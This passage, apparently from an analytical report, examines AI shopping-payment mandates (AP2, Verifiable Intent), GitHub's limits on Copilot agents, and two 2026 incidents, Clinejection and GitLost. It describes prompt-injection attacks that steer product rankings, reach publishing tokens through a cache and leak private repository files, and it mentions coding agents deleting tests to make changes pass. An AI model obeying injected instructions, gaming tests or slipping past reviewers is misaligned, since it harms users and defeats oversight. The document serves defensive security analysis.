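2. The trusted surface displays the mandates. The user approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them with the user's key.
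3. The agent finds a listed pair for $110. The merchant prepares the order and signs it, which commits the merchant to those goods at that price.
4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for the order with its own key.
5. The wallet checks the open and closed payment mandates. The amount is within the limit and the shop is on the list, so the wallet gives the agent a payment token for this purchase.
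6. The agent sends the merchant the token and both checkout mandates. The merchant checks that the order is the one it signed and that the shoes are on the user's list.
7. The payment processor checks the payment mandates and charges the card. It then signs a payment receipt, and the merchant signs a checkout receipt.

The documents refer to one another by hash, written as H here:

```
Document         Signer     Main contents
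signed order     merchant   1 pair of shoes, $110
open checkout    user       products, shops, agent's key
open payment     user       limit, shops, agent's key, H(open checkout)
closed checkout  agent      H(signed order), H(open checkout)
closed payment   agent      H(signed order), H(open payment),
                            $110, shop, card
```

These references prevent several kinds of reuse. If a thief copies the closed payment mandate and tries to buy a $110 coat from the same shop, the payment fails because the coat's order has a different hash. A thief who copies the open mandates can't close them without the agent's private key. The agent can't attach its closed payment mandate to a more permissive open one that the user signed last month for a laptop, because the closed mandate contains a hash that matches only the open payment mandate for the shoes. The agent also can't use that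 open payment mandate with a different open checkout mandate, because it contains the hash of the original one.

The design also limits what each party learns. The agent reveals only the relevant entries in the user's lists, so the shop that makes the sale need not learn about the other shop or the other acceptable shoes. The wallet receives the payee, the amount and the order's hash, but not the order itself. A wallet could try to identify the order by hashing every $110 product in the shop's catalogue, so the merchant's signature must include a random element that makes such guessing impractical. Only the payment side receives the price limit, so the merchant cannot use it to raise the price to $119.99. This protection is lost if the merchant acts as its own payment processor, which AP2 permits.

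Because of this split, only the merchant checks the products. The wallet would fund a $110 garden hose from the right shop. The merchant has a reason to be lenient because it profits from the sale, but it also has a reason to check because the mandate is its evidence if the user complains. If it skips the check, an investigator can later use the shared hash to link the two mandates and find the mismatch, though who must bear the cost is a separate legal question.

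### What the user actually signs

An open checkout mandate in AP2 can list acceptable products only by identifier, often the shop's stock number, so the agent has to turn a request for "running shoes" into a list of specific products. Each entry also has a title for the user to read, but the matching rule compares only the identifiers. A compromised agent could put the title of a well-known shoe next to the number of a different product, and the user would probably approve it unless the trusted surface looked up the number in the shop's catalogue. The product list is also separate from the shop list, so a stock number taken from one shop could match a different product at another listed shop.

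The product list is optional. An agent could ask the user to sign a mandate that names only the shops and a price limit of $120, and it could then buy anything those shops sell for under that amount. A merchant that finds a request too vague can require the user to return and confirm the purchase. If software doesn't recognise a type of limit, it must treat the check as failed. Both rules are sensible, but the item may sell out before the user returns.

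AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about currency units. It defines the price limit in cents, but one example gives a maximum of 100.50. A wallet that read this figure as cents would refuse almost everything, while one that read a limit of 11,999 cents as dollars would allow a payment a hundred times too large. Developers should catch such a mistake in testing, but the signature would be valid in both cases.

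Someone other than the user may sign the user's mandate. AP2 allows two arrangements. In the first, an outside issuer such as a bank vouches for a key that the user controls. In the second, the company that supplies the agent signs the mandate after recording the user's approval on its own screen. The specification's sample mandates use such a company's key. The second arrangement has the same advantage and weakness as the provider-signed delegation tokens in South and colleagues' proposal. Merchants must also decide which agent companies to trust.

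AP2 relies mostly on expiry to end a mandate. It recommends the shortest lifetime that allows the agent to finish, and its sample mandates last an hour. An hour wouldn't be long enough for another of its examples, in which an agent waits for a pair of shoes to drop below $100. For longer tasks, AP2 recommends that the shopping agent let the user manage active mandates, but it doesn't specify how a user could cancel one through a trusted surface outside the agent. Relying on the agent to cancel its own authority is awkward because the protocol treats the agent as a possible attacker. The user could ask the issuer to block the card, but that would stop all other payments on it too.

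### What a hostile agent can still do

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is "infeasible" and requires designers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker, including agents that work for the merchant or the wallet. All checks on mandates must therefore run in ordinary code, even when a language model handles the rest of the conversation.

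If the other parties carry out their checks, an attacker who controls the shopping agent can't pay an unlisted shop or exceed the price limit in a single payment. The attacker also can't buy a product that isn't on the user's list, change the amount after signing, or use a payment token for a different order. These protections don't depend on the model resisting the attack.

Signed mandates offer less protection against buying twice. The agent could sign closed mandates for a $110 pair at each of the two shops, and the user would receive two pairs for $220. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. But it assigns this duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the shopping agent, meaning the language model, which it also treats as a potential attacker. Elsewhere AP2 makes the better recommendation to put the agent's key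 behind ordinary code that inspects each mandate before signing. Wallets, card networks and payment processors may refuse overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. Requiring wallets to refuse them would be safer, since a wallet can record every payment it funds.

AP2 also allows repeat purchases, for example once a month for up to a year within a total budget. If the user allows payment from two wallets, the wallets would need a shared ledger to enforce that budget. Version 0.2 avoids the problem of several sub-agents drawing on one mandate, because it does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

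The agent can still make a bad choice among permitted products, which AP2 calls "manipulated discovery". The merchant's signature shows that the offer is genuine and the mandate caps the loss, but AP2 isn't designed to make the agent choose well.

### Testing AP2 with prompt injection

In *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026), Debi, Zhu and Gupta built a shopping system on AP2 and attacked it. The paper gives no AP2 version number, but the system used the protocol's original intent, cart and payment mandates, which date from when the documentation labelled AP2 "v0.1-alpha". The user was present to approve each mandate. Four agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as the shopping agent, merchant, payment processor and credentials provider. The user always asked for basketball shoes for outdoor use.

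| Condition | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | no irrelevant product ranked first |
| A merchant hides instructions in a product description | 10 | the merchant's product ranked first in all 10, clearly against the user's wishes in 6 |
| A user tries to obtain other customers' data | 10 | the system exposed data in 2 trials and made partial attempts to retrieve it in 3 more |

In the other four trials of the ranking attack, the product partly suited the request, so it was harder to tell how much the hidden instructions had mattered. In one of the data leaks, the system accepted the attacker's claim to be another customer and retrieved that customer's details without checking again. None of the attacks required breaking a signature, and the mandates remained cryptographically valid.

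The experiment is small, with one shopping task, one model and handwritten attacks. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%, and two in ten with anything from about 3% to 56%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model, and newer ones resist some kinds of prompt injection much better. Debi and colleagues measured which product ranked first, not which one the user bought. A user who had asked for a particular brand could have noticed the wrong one in the cart and refused to sign.

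Even so, the ranking result is worrying for version 0.2, which lets the agent buy without showing anyone the cart. In the test, the user might have caught a manipulated ranking at the approval step, but in an overnight purchase the top-ranked product could go straight to payment if it met the limits. A list of exact products would help, because the merchant's check would reject an attacker's shoe that wasn't on it. But the agent drafts that list, so an attacker who influences the search before the user signs might get the shoe included.

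The new version deals with the data leak somewhat better. Wallets must verify mandates in ordinary code and release a payment token only after receiving a valid mandate, so someone couldn't get another customer's token just by claiming to be that customer. The rule doesn't cover other data a wallet might store, such as delivery addresses. A wallet that lets a language model decide whose address to retrieve could fail in the same way as the test system. Debi and colleagues recommend checking the authenticated user's identity outside the model before releasing any sensitive data. This is ordinary access control and needs no change to AP2.

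### Mastercard's version

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) is a draft specification that the company developed with Google and also gave to FIDO. It is compatible with AP2 and very similar for purchases made in the user's absence, with three layers of signatures:

- The credentials provider signs a statement that links the user's card to a key on the user's device. It lasts about a year.
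- The user's device signs the purchase limits and names the agent's key. These limits last between 24 hours and 30 days.
- The agent signs the final payment details for the card network and the final order for the merchant. These last about five minutes.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and AP2 differ mainly in who vouches for the user. Verifiable Intent always starts with a credentials provider and a key on the user's device, whereas AP2 also lets the agent's supplier sign on the user's behalf. Verifiable Intent gives better evidence of the user's approval, but it requires every user to have such a credential. Its authorizations can last up to a month, which suits agents that wait for a price to fall but also gives an attacker that long to exploit limits the user has forgotten.

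Mastercard is unusually explicit about which parts of a request its software enforces. The system checks the amount, payee and merchant when the agent pays, but the product name, brand, colour and size are only informational. If the user signs a request for blue shoes in size 9 and the agent buys red ones in size 7, the purchase could pass those checks, although the signed description would support the user's complaint. Verifiable Intent also supports lists of exact products, which could prevent this error if each colour and size had its own product number.

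Real use has barely begun. AP2's sample programs use simulated payment providers. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that an agent using Verifiable Intent bought a cup of coffee in a live transaction. This shows that the system can complete a payment, but buying coffee is an easy test of whether an agent understands what someone wants. Other card companies are working on similar records. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, is developing a framework to let the parties to a payment see what the consumer authorised.

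### Bad purchases within the limits

A mandate proves that the user, or a company acting for the user, approved certain limits. AP2's designers describe it as proof of the user's intent, which is less accurate because an agent can obey every limit and still buy something the user wouldn't want. In the running shoe example, the signatures, hashes and receipts would all be correct even if the agent bought the least comfortable pair on the list, paid $119 for shoes that the other shop sells for $70, or chose a shop with slow delivery and no returns. They would also be correct if the agent bought the shoes an hour after the user had found a pair elsewhere.

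The gap is wider for requests that depend on judgment. In one of AP2's examples, an agent buys two concert tickets close to the main stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The payment mandate can enforce the $1,000 limit. Version 0.2 has no rule for "close to the main stage", so the agent would need to list acceptable seats in advance, which it could do only if the seller had published the seat numbers. Developers can add new kinds of limit, but must supply an exact procedure for checking each one. They could write one for the distance between a seat and the stage, but it's hard to see how they could write one for a good view or for shoes that the user will like.

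Users can tighten the limits by choosing the exact product themselves. The agent then does little more than wait for the right price and pay, which is useful and probably the safest way to use these mandates today. The more the user wants the agent to decide, the more bad purchases the mandate has to allow. Approving a code patch before an agent writes it involves the same trade-off. A low price limit caps the loss on each purchase, whoever chooses the product. For expensive purchases, the user could add a second check, such as a wallet that needs several people to sign.

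Companies that promise refunds have to deal with this gap as well. On 13 October 2026, American Express published a framework for recording customers' instructions, to work alongside a planned scheme that would protect cardholders from charges caused by agents' mistakes. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the scheme may exclude requests whose intent is "subjective or non-verifiable", such as those for the "best" product or a "really nice" one. Such an exclusion would be understandable, because the company couldn't tell from a signed record of the request whether the agent had made a mistake. But people often delegate shopping because they want someone else to work out which product is best. In an August survey cited in the same article, 60% of respondents worried that an agent would overspend and 58% that it would buy the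 wrong item. Mandates are a good way to limit overspending, provided that somebody prevents duplicate purchases, but they only partly protect against buying the wrong item.

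## What GitHub lets its coding agent do

Software companies often require someone other than the author to check a code change before it takes effect because, unlike a purchase with a price limit, a bad change has no cap on the loss it can cause. GitHub applies the same idea to its own AI programmer, Copilot cloud agent (formerly Copilot coding agent).

A developer gives the agent a task, such as fixing a billing bug, and it works in the background on a branch. It then opens a pull request, which proposes merging the branch into the main code and shows what would change. Administrators can set rules for pull requests, such as requiring two reviewers to approve each one. Many repositories also have workflows, scripts that GitHub runs automatically when someone proposes or merges code. Most run tests, but some publish releases.

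### The default limits

Only people with write access to a repository can start the agent. GitHub then limits what it can do:

- It can push to a single branch, which is either the branch of an existing pull request or a new one whose name starts with "copilot/".
- It can make simple pushes, but can't run "git push" or any other git command directly.
- It opens pull requests as drafts. It can't mark them as ready for review, approve them or merge them.
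- Workflows don't run on its code until a person with write access clicks a button to allow them.
- The person who asked for a pull request can't approve it.

The last limit stops a developer from having the agent write a change and then approving it alone, which would be possible if the agent counted as the only author. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells developers that their own approval won't count and that another reviewer must approve.

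GitHub never shows the agent comments from people without write access, so the stranger who asked for stored passwords in a comment on the bug report would fail. GitHub also strips out hidden text. But visible instructions could probably still reach the agent in a file it reads, or in a bug report that a stranger wrote and a developer assigned to it. A firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can contact, but the default list of allowed addresses in GitHub's advice to large companies includes public package registries as well as GitHub's own services.

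Workflows need a separate safeguard because they may have access to passwords and tokens that the agent lacks. If someone tricked the agent into writing a malicious test, a workflow could run it with those credentials before anyone had merged the code, so the limits on merging would not prevent the attack.

Administrators can disable the agent for a repository, and each session ends after at most 59 minutes. Neither undoes a change that somebody has already merged. GitHub enforces these limits on its own servers, so they apply even if the model doesn't follow instructions. They still depend on GitHub and on whoever controls the repository's settings.

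### How the limits have changed

The agent originally couldn't sign commits, git's records of changes, so GitHub disabled it in repositories that required signatures or had other rules it couldn't follow. In November 2025, GitHub began letting administrators exempt the agent from selected rules while still applying them to people, according to its *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets*. The agent has no exemptions by default. GitHub advises large companies not to exempt agents' changes from existing checks, so this option is best kept for rules the agent can't follow.

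By default, GitHub waits for a person's approval before running workflows on the agent's code, as it does for outside contributors to open-source projects. This protects credentials but delays test results. In March 2026, GitHub added an option to skip approval, which *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* presents as a way to work faster "despite the risks". Users can also set up automations, which start the agent on a schedule or in response to events. GitHub relies on the approval step to stop an automation's pull request from setting off further workflows, so skipping approval could remove that protection too.

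GitHub's coding agent started signing every commit in April, which removed one of its original obstacles. It can now work in repositories that require signed commits, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*. Administrators no longer need to exempt it from that rule.

Since then GitHub has added both new powers and new checks. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026) describes Agent Merge, a Copilot feature that follows a pull request through review, fixes failing tests and waits until the repository's conditions for merging are met. If the developer allows it, Agent Merge can also complete the merge, which the cloud agent still can't do for its own work. By September, Agent Merge was in public preview in the code editor VS Code (GitHub, 2026).

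In August, GitHub let people start the cloud agent from a Microsoft Teams conversation, where several people may steer the work. Administrators can require one more approval than usual for pull requests started this way, which GitHub (2026) says is meant to keep a person involved before the agent's work ships. Eleven days later, on 1 September, GitHub added an option to let Copilot's own approval count, which can reduce the number of people involved.

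### What "Verified" means

GitHub marks the agent's signed commits as "Verified", which shows that GitHub's agent service signed them and that their contents haven't changed since. Git lets anyone enter any name as a commit's author, so someone could put Copilot's name on malicious code, but the commit wouldn't have the agent's signature.

The Verified mark doesn't prove who asked for the code. GitHub lists the agent as the commit's author and the developer who requested the work as co-author, and adds a link to the session log. The git signature covers the commit message, which names the co-author, as well as the files, so changing that name later would invalidate the signature. But the developer hasn't signed anything. The co-author line is GitHub's record of whose account started the task, so if a thief used that account, the commit would still name the developer and be marked Verified.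 When an automation starts the task, GitHub names the person who created the automation, who may have done so months earlier and never seen the task.

The Verified mark also doesn't show that anyone understood the change. The agent signs its commits before people review them, so a fix that introduces a serious bug gets the same mark as a correct one. An agent that followed an injected instruction would also produce Verified commits. Some companies may have required signatures to trace every commit to an employee's key. The agent's commits meet the signature requirement, but the signature traces them only to GitHub's service.

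An investigator needs the session transcript, which includes the agent's commands and test results, to find out why the agent made a change. GitHub lets enterprise administrators review sessions from the last 28 days, but they can't export the transcripts. They can keep the audit log for longer, but it records only events, with fields for the user, the session and whether an agent acted. If a company discovers a bad commit after two months, it may be able to prove that the agent made it but be unable to find out why.

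### Counting Copilot as a reviewer

Copilot code review is a separate product that reads pull requests and comments on them. It accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to the company's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Until September its reviews were only advice. Administrators can now let it submit an approval that counts towards the number a repository requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. This option is in public preview and off by default.

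Suppose the developer asks the cloud agent to fix the billing bug. The developer's own approval doesn't count, so these are the fewest approvals that would satisfy the rule:

| Approvals required | If Copilot's doesn't count | If Copilot's counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one colleague | Copilot |
| 2 | two colleagues | Copilot and one colleague |
| 3 | three colleagues | Copilot and two colleagues |

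The right-hand column is based on the assumption that Copilot's reviewer can approve code written by Copilot's cloud agent. This is probably true, although GitHub doesn't say so directly. GitHub does say that the cloud agent can't approve pull requests and that a person must review and merge its drafts. But the reviewer uses a different account, and according to GitHub's instructions, its approval satisfies the rule as a teammate's would. The instructions list no exception for the agent's code. Since late August, GitHub (2026) has also let the reviewer automatically review the agent's pull requests.

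In a repository that requires one approval, this would partly reopen the loophole that GitHub closed by excluding the requester. One developer could ask for a change, get Copilot's approval and merge it, or leave the merge to Agent Merge. GitHub advises companies to require an approved pull request so that developers can't unilaterally add "unvetted" agent work to important code. Even if a company counts Copilot's review as vetting, no second person has seen the work, and many companies wrote their approval rules to ensure that one would.

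Any new commit cancels Copilot's approval, so the agent can't get a harmless patch approved and then add something harmful. Someone can request another review, or administrators can have Copilot review every push automatically.

Repeated reviews also give a bad change more chances to pass. A GitHub post reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer that finds a particular bug 60% of the time. The chance that at least one review finds it rises to 84% with two independent runs and 94% with three. This helps if one finding can block the change. But if one clean review is enough for approval, the bug has a 1 − 0.6³ = 78% chance of getting through in three attempts. The agent would normally fix a bug once the reviewer had found it, so this is mainly a risk when an attacker controls the agent or a developer keeps requesting reviews until Copilot approves.

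The reviewer can also take instructions from the change it is reviewing. Copilot reads a repository's review guidelines from the proposed branch instead of the main one, so developers can test new guidelines before merging them. A hijacked agent could write in the guidelines that the billing code has already passed a security audit, and the reviewer would treat this as guidance. GitHub recommends requiring a person to review any change to the guideline files.

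Administrators can restrict Copilot's approvals at three levels. An enterprise can leave them off everywhere or let each of its organisations decide. An organisation can turn them on or off for all its repositories, enable them for selected ones or leave the choice to each repository's administrators. Within a repository, administrators can choose the file paths where Copilot may approve changes, for example by including documentation but not billing code, workflows or the reviewer's own guidelines.

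### Speed and shared mistakes

GitHub's general argument for AI review is that agents now write more code than people can read line by line. Copilot is certainly fast. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) gives figures for its three settings, which combine the findings of several AI reviewers into one review:

| Setting | Reviewers | Median time | Median cost | Estimated share of issues caught |
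|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | about 4 minutes | $0.19 | 57% |
| Balanced | 3 | about 4 minutes | $1.18 | 61% |
| Max | 8 | 12 minutes | $7.90 | 67% |

An AI reviewer can also check every change against the same guidelines, while a busy colleague may approve one after a quick look. There is some evidence that AI approvals can work. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) describes a rival product that approves routine changes on GitHub under a policy the team writes in plain language. Anthropic uses it on many of its own pull requests. Between June and September, the company's Claude Code team more than doubled the number of changes it merged, and the share that people later reversed fell by over 40%. This is encouraging, but the team's coding tools may have improved over the same months, and people reverse a change only after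 someone notices a problem.

GitHub's estimates imply that Copilot misses at least a third of the issues in the code it reviews. The true share is probably higher, because GitHub compared Copilot's comments with issues that people or other agents had found, which leaves out bugs that everyone missed. The estimates are also about comments, while administrators deciding whether to count Copilot's approval would need to know how often it approves changes it should have rejected. GitHub's post doesn't include that figure.

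An author and a reviewer built on similar models may also make the same mistakes. GitHub says each model has blind spots from its training, and some bugs remain hard for it to find however many times it reviews the code. On a benchmark of 219 proposed changes, the best single-model setup caught 61.3% of critical bugs at $3 per review. Combining OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 raised this to 66.2%, a modest gain. The two cheaper review settings, Lite and Balanced, use only OpenAI models, while Max adds Opus 5.5. If the coding agent also runs on an OpenAI model, Lite and Balanced provide no reviewer from another company.

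The cloud agent's default routine makes this worse. Before completing a pull request, the agent gets a review from Copilot code review and tries to fix whatever the review finds. The remaining bugs will tend to be ones that Copilot code review misses, so a later approval from it adds less assurance than its average performance suggests.

Catching some mistakes requires knowledge that neither model has. @IT's Japanese-language article *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026) summarises a guide to reviewing agents' code that GitHub published in May. The guide warns that agents sometimes delete or skip tests to make a change pass, and that they may leave out a permission check in code the tests never reach. Agents also don't know about a company's past incidents, or about operating constraints not recorded in the repository. GitHub recommended using automated review to filter changes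 before human review, not to replace it. This is still good advice for important code, although the September option lets administrators ignore it.

A company that wants to keep two human reviewers after turning on Copilot's approvals could raise its rule from two approvals to three. That works only if Copilot is the only AI whose approval counts. If the repository also used Anthropic's product, two of the three approvals might come from software. Counting human approvals separately is more reliable. *Enforce governance with GitHub controls*, a training page from GitHub's owner, Microsoft, includes a sample workflow that requires at least one person's approval, regardless of any other approvals.

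## When repository permissions were turned against their owners

GitHub sets the limits on its own Copilot cloud agent, but companies can build an agent into a workflow and choose its permissions themselves. Two cases from 2026 show how this can go wrong. At Cline, which makes an open-source coding tool, an agent that had no permission to publish software gave strangers a possible way to get the publishing credentials. In a security test called GitLost, an agent with access to private code posted some of it publicly.

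### From an issue to a release

An issue is a report or request attached to a repository. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open one on a public repository. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that started Anthropic's Claude whenever a new issue arrived, to analyse the issue and reply. The agent could run any command on the temporary machine that hosted the workflow, but its GitHub permissions only allowed it to read the repository and write to issues, not to change code or publish a release.

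The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, traced how a stranger could still get from an issue to Cline's publishing tokens:

| Who or what | Authority | What it led to |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a GitHub account | write an issue | the issue's title became part of the agent's instructions |
| Issue-sorting agent | run commands | the commands could add files to the repository's cache |
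| Cache | supply saved files to workflows | the nightly release workflow ran some of those files |
| Nightly release workflow | use the publishing tokens | code running there could copy them |
| Holder of a token | publish Cline's software | users would install it as an update |

A cache stores files that workflows would otherwise have to download again on each run. All the workflows on Cline's main branch, including the agent's, shared one cache. A list of the agent's permissions wouldn't have revealed the danger, because none of them covered publishing. Finding it required asking what the agent could change and which other programs relied on that. A program that can change the code another program runs effectively has that program's permissions too. The release workflow was a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler, because it would have used its own authority on behalf of whoever had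 planted files in the cache.

The agent wasn't allowed to delete or overwrite files in the cache. But GitHub removes the least recently used files when a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, so a program that could only add files could force out the old ones and put its own in their place. GitHub used to remove files once a day, but in November 2025, a month before Cline added its agent, it began removing them immediately. Khan says this change made such attacks much easier.

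The release workflow's tokens, which Cline used for nightly test versions, could also publish production versions to all users. The two marketplaces for Cline's code-editor extension tie a token to the publisher, not to one product. On npm, the registry where Cline distributes its command-line program, the test and production versions belonged to the same package.

Cline told Khan that production releases had required a maintainer's approval. That rule applied to Cline's own release process, but npm would accept a release from anyone with a valid token. Requiring more reviewers for code changes wouldn't have helped either, since a thief with the token didn't need to change the repository.

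### Five weeks of unanswered reports

Khan found the weakness in late December and tried to report it privately before publishing it:

- **1 January 2026:** Khan reports the problem through GitHub's private reporting system and by email.
- **8 January to 7 February:** He writes to a Cline developer, the chief executive and the company's security address. He receives only a ticket number.
- **9 February:** He publishes his findings. Within 30 minutes, Cline removes the vulnerable workflows and starts replacing its credentials.
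- **10 February:** An anonymous person tells Khan that they have Cline's credentials for npm and one of the extension marketplaces, and that these still work. Khan forwards the message to Cline.
- **11 February:** Cline replies that it has replaced all its publishing credentials and that the old ones no longer work.
- **17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time:** Someone uses the old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.
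- **17 February, 11:23 a.m.:** Cline publishes a clean version. It also marks 2.3.0 as one to avoid and revokes the token.

The unauthorised version was live for about eight hours. The security firm StepSecurity estimated that it was downloaded 4,000 times, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer.

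*Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), describes the effect on users as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline's program was otherwise identical to the previous version. But an attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware, and users hadn't asked for a second agent on their machines. The extension, which by Cline's count has over 5 million installations, was unaffected because Cline had replaced its tokens correctly.

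### Deleting the wrong token

On 9 February, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Rizwan says the team then checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which listed no active ones. The exposed token was a type that the page didn't display. It worked for another eight days because everyone at Cline thought it was gone, whereas estimates of exposure before revocation are usually in seconds or minutes.

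Trying the old token and confirming that npm refused it would have been the most reliable check. Cline now requires its staff to test the revocation or match the credential's fingerprint instead of relying on a management page.

The anonymous message gave Cline a second chance to find the mistake. In its reply to Khan, the company said it had audited every release up to 9 February and found none that it hadn't authorised. This was true, but the audit couldn't show whether a thief had a token and was waiting to use it. Cline also noted that authorised accounts had published all the npm versions. This was weak evidence, because a release made with a stolen token appears under the token owner's account. Cline also compared the packages with the source code, which was a much better test.

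### What nobody has confirmed about the theft

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the person behind the February release exploited the flaw Khan had reported, though Khan only presumes this. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have reached the tokens through the agent, but doesn't present evidence that this attacker did.

Khan's explanation is probably right. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly workflow failed several times in a way typical of a tampered cache, and the workflow that published test versions to npm failed in the same way. The tampering may have involved a tool Khan had released publicly. But the failures don't prove that anyone copied a token, and Khan says another researcher might have caused them. Nobody has publicly identified the person who published version 2.3.0, or established whether that person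 also sent the anonymous message.

It is also unclear whether whoever tampered with the cache got in through the issue-sorting agent, though Khan calls it the most obvious path. In his tests on a copy of the repository, the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, followed his injected instructions every time. A newer model might have refused more often, but Cline would still have been relying on the model to protect its publishing tokens.

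### Breaking the route to the tokens

If the attacker did come through the agent, several measures could have prevented the release:

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| No command access for the agent | strangers couldn't have used it to run code |
| No shared cache for release workflows | planted files couldn't have reached the tokens |
| Separate packages and tokens for test versions | a stolen test token couldn't have published to ordinary users |
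| Short-lived publishing credentials | a stolen credential would have expired long before 17 February |

Separating the caches would have been the simplest safeguard, and would have added a few minutes to each release. Cline has stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. It has also removed the issue-sorting agent, and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands.

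Cline no longer keeps a long-lived npm token. GitHub now identifies the running workflow to npm through OpenID Connect, and npm accepts the release based on that identity. This removes the kind of token somebody used on 17 February, but it wouldn't stop malicious code already inside the release workflow. That code could publish during the run, and the release would carry a genuine record linking it to Cline's workflow. Short-lived credentials therefore work best with separate caches.

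Khan also recommended publishing test versions under a separate name, with credentials that work only for that name. Cline's published list of changes doesn't include this. Doing so would add a useful safeguard, because test versions go out every night and a mistake in that workflow could otherwise still affect production.

### Publishing a private file in a comment

Agents with read-only access can still leak what they read. Microsoft (2026) advises treating any AI workflow as high-risk if it processes untrusted GitHub text and also has access to secrets, tools for reading files or a way to communicate with outsiders. Its researchers found that Claude Code could read the Anthropic key stored in the workflow it was running in. Anthropic has since blocked access to the system files involved.

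GitLost needed no stolen key. It concerned GitHub Agentic Workflows, which let a team describe an automation in ordinary language and have an agent carry it out. GitHub (2026) opened the feature to the public as a preview on 11 June and suggests using it to sort issues, investigate failed tests and update documentation. In Levi (2026), in *GitLost*, the security firm Noma describes an attack on a workflow with four features:

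- It started when somebody, or an automatic rule, assigned an issue.
- The agent read the issue's title and body.
- The agent could reply with a public comment.
- The agent could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

Noma wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automatic rule assigned the issue, and the agent followed the instructions in it. The agent fetched the README, or introductory file, from a private repository and posted its contents publicly. GitHub's guardrails against such requests failed when Noma reworded the instruction.

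Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes that Noma used its own repositories, not a real organisation's. According to *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026), there were no confirmed reports of anyone using the attack in the wild as of September.

Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a similar, earlier attack from May 2025, in which a public issue led an agent to reveal information from its user's private repositories. He calls the combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta", and removing any one of the three prevents the leak.

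In GitLost, access to private data was the easiest thing to remove. According to GitHub's documentation from May, an agent can read only the current repository and public ones by default. To let it read other private repositories, a team has to supply an additional credential. Without that credential, the agent would have had no private file to post. Another setting lists the repositories an agent may read, but it defaults to everything the credential can reach, so narrowing the credential itself is safer.

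Preventing the agent from posting public comments would also have worked. It could have sent a draft to a maintainer, who would probably have noticed the contents of a private file in a reply to a stranger. Or it could have only labeled issues from a fixed set. An attacker could still extract information through the choice of label, but with ten labels this is at most about 3.3 bits per choice, far too little to leak a file.

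Separate caches and short-lived credentials would have made no difference, because the agent completed the attack in a single run, using access its owner had given it. Hiding the credentials from the agent, as GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes, wouldn't have helped either, since the agent could still have requested and received a private file.

GitHub kept the attacker out of the private repository, but its contents leaked because the owner had given access to an agent that took instructions from strangers. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), therefore goes too far when he argues that a private repository "was never a security boundary". His practical advice is better. He suggests assuming that one well-written issue could make public anything such an agent can read.

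### Filtering what the agent reads

Noma also recommended never treating text from users as trusted instructions. That is hard to apply to an agent whose job is to act on requests in issues. GitHub's alternative is integrity filtering, which hides text from the agent according to how far GitHub trusts its source. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from the company's research group, describes five levels:

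| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Merged | code and pull requests already merged into the main branch |
| Approved | text from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | text from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | text from anonymous users and newcomers with no history |
| Blocked | text from users whom the maintainers have blocked |

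The team sets a minimum level, and ordinary code removes everything below it before the agent sees the results. The default minimum for public repositories is "approved".

Suppose a newcomer reports the billing bug. The report starts at "none", so the agent doesn't see it. If the team has set up an approval label, a maintainer can read the report and add the label, which raises the report to "approved". The team can also let maintainers approve a comment with a thumbs-up or hide it with a thumbs-down. A thumbs-down overrides any approval, and a blocked user's text always stays hidden.

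This is a sensible way to keep strangers' instructions away from an agent that updates documentation or reviews merged code. It works less well for sorting issues, because strangers write many of them. GitHub Next suggests that such agents could use the "unapproved" level, which still excludes users with no history. An attacker could get past that restriction by first making a harmless contribution. If the team keeps the stricter level, a maintainer has to read each newcomer's issue before the agent can sort it, which removes much of the agent's benefit.

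Noma's test may not show whether the default filter would have stopped a stranger, because GitHub counts an issue from a repository's owner as approved and Noma owned the repositories it attacked. Even if the filter works perfectly, an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can write approved text, as GitHub Next acknowledges. GitHub Next also said, before Noma published its findings, that integrity filtering could not prevent leaks between repositories.

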